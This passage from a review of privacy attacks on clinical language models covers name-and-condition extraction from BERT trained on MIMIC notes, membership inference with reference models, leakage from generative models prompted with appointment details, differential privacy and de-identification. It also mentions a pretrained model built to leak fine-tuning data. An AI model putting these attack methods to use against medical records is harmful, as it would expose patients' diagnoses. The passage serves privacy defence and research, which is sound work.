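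The first test used prompts of the form "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and measured how probable each condition was as the missing text. For conditions taken from diagnosis codes, the AUROC was 0.614. Ranking the conditions by their frequency in MIMIC-III gave 0.926. That ranking is the same for every patient and reveals nothing about any individual, so an attack on the model is useful only if it scores higher.

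Lehman and colleagues also tried to make the attack easier. In one version they added the patient's name to every sentence of the notes. In another they pretrained BERT only on artificial sentences that each linked a patient's name to one of their conditions.

| Method | AUROC, coded conditions | AUROC, conditions found in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by frequency | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| BERT pretrained on the notes | 0.614 | 0.529 |
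| Large BERT pretrained on the notes | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| BERT, name added to every sentence | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| BERT, artificial sentences only | 0.614 | 0.784 |

Even with the artificial sentences, the model scored lower than the frequency ranking. On conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, where frequency helps less, it scored 0.570 and the ranking scored 0.794.

The team then tried *probing*, in which a second classifier learns to predict something from the model's vectors. They trained it on patients whose conditions they already knew, and its AUROC was 0.917 when the input contained the patient's name and a condition, but 0.932 with the condition alone. The classifier had therefore mostly learned which conditions were common. When they trained a separate classifier for each condition, so that knowing how common it was no longer helped, the average scores were between 0.44 and 0.58,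 or roughly chance. They also failed to tell which names had been in the pretraining text.

The text-generation results are harder to interpret. The team generated 500,000 passages from the model and looked for sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition. The patient had the condition in 23.5% of these sentences, compared with 12.2% for plain BERT, which was not trained on MIMIC notes. The difference could be due to memorisation, or to the model generating conditions that are common among MIMIC patients. The figure was only 4.2% for the model trained on notes with a name in every sentence, perhaps because its output was poor. The name-detection software also wrongly labelled words such as "young" and "date" as names.

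Lehman and colleagues call these last results inconclusive and warn that better attacks might succeed. Only 0.3% of the sentences in their notes contain a patient's last name, and other hospitals may use names more often. The team advises researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified text.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In *membership inference*, a less ambitious attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to work out whether it was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on all of a hospital's notes, success would reveal little more than that the person in the record had been a patient there. But if a clinic trained a classifier only on the notes of its HIV patients, an attacker with a note about one patient's sprained ankle could learn that the patient has HIV.

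Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, trained BERT, GPT-2 and the smaller DistilBERT on hospital notes. Their simplest attack uses the model's loss, here the average of −log p over the hidden or next tokens. Models usually have a lower loss on their training text, so the attack labels a passage as training data if its loss is below the training average. More intrusive attacks use the model's internal attention weights or gradients. The team measured leakage as

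leakage = recall − false positive rate

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. The highest value for single passages was about 7%, for GPT-2. Leakage was lower for models trained on hidden words, such as BERT, and lowest for DistilBERT. It rose when the attacker combined all of a patient's notes, and it tended to be higher for patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses.

Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues obtained very different results in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). They attacked the models that Lehman and colleagues had pretrained by comparing each passage's probability under the clinical model with its probability under a *reference model* pretrained on PubMed abstracts.

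The comparison helps because the loss depends on how predictable a passage is as well as on whether the model trained on it. In this invented example, a stock phrase was not in the training data and an unusual sentence was:

| Passage | In training data | Loss, clinical model | Loss, reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient denies chest pain" | No | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "Fell off ladder at brother's vineyard" | Yes | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

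An attacker who looks only at the clinical model's loss would get both passages wrong, because the stock phrase has the lower loss. An attacker who uses the difference between the two losses would get both right. Taking the difference removes much of the effect of predictable wording, and most of what remains comes from the clinical model's training.

On passages from MIMIC-III, the reference model raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.90. At a false positive rate of 10%, recall rose from 15.6% to 79.2%. Plain BERT worked almost as well as the reference model, with an AUROC of 0.88, so an attacker can download everything needed except the record itself. When the attacker combined all of a patient's notes, the AUROC was 0.99.

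The reference model explains only part of the gap between the two studies. Mireshghallah and colleagues also ran the simple loss attack, with the same kind of threshold as Jagannatha and colleagues. The attack's precision and recall imply a leakage of about 21%, three times the highest figure in the earlier study. Differences in the models and their training must therefore have contributed to the gap too.

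An attack with an AUROC of 0.90 could also be wrong about most of the records it flags as training data. Half of the passages in the test were training data. If only one in 100 of an attacker's candidate records had been in the training data, a recall of 79.2% and a false positive rate of 10% would give a precision of about 7%. The attack is most dangerous when someone already has good reason to suspect that a particular person's record was used.

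### Classifiers after fine-tuning

Those attacks targeted pretrained models, but a hospital is more likely to share a fine-tuned classifier. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes earlier work that links an attacker's advantage to the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. This gap can be large when an encoder with 110 million weights is fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled notes.

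Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, attacked a classifier that assigns the 50 most common diagnosis codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The classifier is a recurrent network, not a BERT model, and was trained on 8,066 notes. Although these notes were de-identified, the attack had an AUROC of 0.79 and a leakage of 47% using only the classifier's 50 probabilities for each note.

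This was a worst-case test, because the team trained the attack on notes they already knew were or were not in the same classifier's training data. A real attacker would normally have to build an imitation of the classifier to get such examples. Using half as many training notes reduced the leakage to 38%, even though smaller training sets usually encourage overfitting. The number of notes alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

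Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, found much less leakage on a similar task. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 44,778 notes, and their attack had an AUROC of 0.565. Using LoRA to train only about half a million weights may have limited memorisation, and the larger training set probably helped too.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, similarly report an AUROC of 0.54 for attacks on an LLM fine-tuned to answer questions about MIMIC-IV records. Rewording the questions and answers made no difference, so the attacker did not need the exact training text. However, their attacks used the model's own probabilities without a reference model, so they may have missed much of the leakage, as the loss attack on Lehman's models did.

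A fine-tuned classifier might also retain pieces of its training text. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a BERT classifier fine-tuned on chest X-ray reports could reproduce parts of them. Part of the evidence is that the text it generated resembled the original reports, which is weak support because radiology reports share so much of their wording. Someone who received only the classifier's labels could not make it generate text.

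None of these studies ran a membership test on a fine-tuned BioBERT, so a hospital that wants to share such a model should run one first, using the model's training notes and similar notes left out of training. Sarkar and colleagues used TensorFlow Privacy, a free library from Google, and a hospital could also compare its model with a reference model.

### Models that generate text

A hospital that fine-tunes or pretrains an LLM instead of an encoder may take on a larger risk, because an attacker can ask the LLM to write a patient's note. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open LLM, on 378,035 notes from US family practices with the patients' real names left in. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note revealed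 a sensitive diagnosis.

With facts such as age, occupation and marital status in the prompt, the average AUROC over six diagnoses was 0.53, close to chance. When the prompt contained what an appointment reminder might show (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice), the AUROC rose to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but was only 0.58 for depression. These figures cover only the generated notes that mentioned the relevant diagnosis.

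Ronaghi and colleagues repeated the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. When the test included the appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.22 lower for these patients, so most of the result came from memorisation rather than guesses based on age or sex. They also found that 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of normal findings, which reveals little about any patient.

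Leakage was more likely to matter in this study because the researchers included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left the notes identifiable and trained the model on them three times. They present the results as proof that such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even so, a family member who has seen an appointment reminder is a much more realistic attacker than someone who already has the patient's notes.

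### Differential privacy and its cost

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual way to achieve this is to cap the influence of each example on every update of the weights and then add random noise to the update.

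The definition also limits membership inference by any method, because recall cannot exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a 1% false positive rate, recall can be at most about 2.7% when ε is 1 and about 55% when ε is 4. When ε is 6 or more, the guarantee sets practically no limit.

A differential privacy guarantee normally covers one record, not one patient. If a patient has k notes in the training data, the ε for that patient can be as high as k times the ε for each note. An ε of 1 for each note therefore gives almost no formal protection to someone with 50 notes.

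Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. Dufour and Duncan's diagnosis-code classifier had a micro F1 of 52.1 without it. The best private versions reached 25.8 at an ε of 2, 28.9 at 4 and 33.0 at 6. For the last two, two larger private models produced artificial notes and scores to train the final classifier. This method took 38 to 49 hours, compared with three hours for ordinary training.

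Membership attacks did no better than chance on any of the private versions, even those with an ε of 6, where the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. This is encouraging, but the attack was only slightly better than chance on the ordinary classifier, and the private versions also had less to reveal because they had learned so little from their training notes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a much smaller loss in performance for BERT models that label chest X-ray reports. With an ε of 10, weighted F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.90 for ordinary LoRA. Full fine-tuning reached 0.96, however, so a hospital that could use it would give up seven points. An ε of 10 also guarantees very little privacy. The task was probably easy, because another BERT model had produced the labels and weighted F1 gives more weight to common findings. A hospital looking for rare sensitive subjects should expect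 a larger loss, since the noise can obscure what the model would learn from a few examples.

Private pretraining involves the same trade-off. When Jagannatha and colleagues added enough noise to keep ε below 1, BERT predicted hidden words in clinical notes worse than it had before training on such notes. With a hundredth of the noise or less, it predicted them better than before that training, and the measured leakage was only about 1%. But ε was then far too large to guarantee privacy, and the team did not use a reference model to test for leakage.

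A hospital could also use differential privacy to train a text generator and then share the artificial notes it produces. In *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark of this approach, BioClinicalBERT's score on one dataset fell from 67.6 with the original text to 61.4 with artificial text generated without differential privacy, and to between 22 and 26 with differentially private text.

### De-identified text, restricted release and local running

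Training on de-identified text can preserve accuracy. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* compared a clinical BERT model pretrained on real notes with one pretrained on notes in which software had replaced the identifying details. The researchers fine-tuned both on original and altered versions of the data for five clinical tasks. Using altered text for both pretraining and fine-tuning did not reduce performance on any of the tasks.

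An attack by Sarkar and colleagues showed that de-identification does not stop membership inference. An attacker who has the original note can remove the names and test what is left. The more serious threat to most patients is an attacker who starts from a name and finds a diagnosis, and de-identification makes that much harder.

Sarkar and colleagues also replaced the notes with artificial ones that GPT-3.5 wrote from key phrases in the originals. The diagnosis-code classifier's micro F1 fell by only one to three points, but the attack's AUROC barely fell either, from 0.75 to between 0.71 and 0.74. Artificial notes that keep most of the useful detail may therefore give little protection against this attack.

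Restricting access to a model can reduce the privacy risk without retraining. Sarkar and colleagues advise against publishing a classifier with its full prediction probabilities if membership in its training data is itself sensitive. A hospital could return only the label, but staff would then lose the scores they need to set thresholds and choose notes for review. Publishing the weights gives an attacker the most freedom, because anyone can run unlimited tests on the model. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers must complete training before using MIMIC, but developers usually publish models trained on it without that requirement.

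Running the classifier locally keeps new records away from outside companies, but it does not remove any patient information held in the model's weights. A hospital should therefore protect a model fine-tuned on sensitive records, and any backups of it, about as carefully as the records themselves. It should also download the starting model from an official source, because *PreCurious* shows that someone can design a pretrained model to leak more of the data that others later use to fine-tune it.

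### Finding the identifiers

De-identification is itself a classification task in which a model labels each token as part of a name, date, place, age, phone number or other identifier, or as none of these. Biomedical encoders can do this, so how well de-identification protects patients depends partly on the encoders' accuracy.

Sounack and colleagues tested ten encoders on 2,434 nursing notes from MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston dataset. The notes contained realistic invented identifiers, which experts had marked. The scores are median F1 over five runs.

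| Encoder | Clinical notes in pretraining | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | None | 74.3 |
| Alsentzer's model ("Clinical BERT") | MIMIC-III | 74.2 |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | None | 81.1 |
| Clinical-BigBird | MIMIC-III | 71.2 |
| Clinical-Longformer | MIMIC-III | 82.3 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | MIMIC-IV | 44.4 |
| ModernBERT, standard size | None | 78.3 |
| ModernBERT, large | None | 82.1 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, standard size | 20 datasets, mostly MIMIC | 82.7 |
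| BioClinical ModernBERT, large | 20 datasets, mostly MIMIC | 83.8 |

Clinical encoders pretrained on MIMIC may do less well on hospital notes than expected, because their training text contains many placeholder tags and almost no real names in clinical sentences. Sounack and colleagues therefore included datasets with realistic invented identifiers, such as the chest X-ray reports in CheXpert Plus, and they credit this variety for their model's good result.

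The table only partly supports that explanation. Clinical ModernBERT's very low score fits it, but Clinical-Longformer, which was pretrained on MIMIC-III notes with their tags, came within half a point of the standard-size BioClinical ModernBERT. Alsentzer's model scored almost the same as BioBERT, from which it was built, so the tags apparently did it little harm. CheXpert Plus also makes up only about 2% of BioClinical ModernBERT's clinical text. The starting model seems to matter at least as much, since the large general ModernBERT scored 82.1 with no specialised pretraining.

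Even the best F1, 83.8, is too low for automatic release. If precision and recall were equal, the model would fail to mark about one identifier in six correctly. Some of these failures would be harmless, because a name counts as missed if the model marks its start or end wrongly. Recall matters most for privacy, so a hospital should accept lower precision to raise it. Deleting a few harmless words does much less damage than leaving in a name.

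Even small error rates leave many identifiers in a large collection. Lehman and colleagues counted 220,782 notes in their MIMIC-III data that mention a patient's last name. If each contained the name once, software with a recall of 83.8% would miss it in about 36,000 notes, and software with a recall of 99% would miss it in about 2,200. Notes with several identifiers are harder to clean completely. If software finds each identifier with a probability of 99%, it will miss at least one in about 10% of notes that contain ten.

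Hospitals can reduce the harm from identifiers their software misses by replacing those it finds with realistic invented ones instead of tags or blanks. A reader who sees a name then cannot easily tell whether it is real. The invented identifiers also give any encoder trained on the notes more natural text. Replacement does not disguise other clues, such as an unusual job or family situation, which Ronaghi and colleagues warn can still identify a patient.

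Missed names are more dangerous when a hospital shares the notes themselves than when it shares an encoder trained on them. A reader of the notes can see the name next to the diagnosis. An attacker with only the encoder would have to extract that link from its weights, which Lehman and colleagues could not do reliably even after adding a name to every sentence of the training notes.
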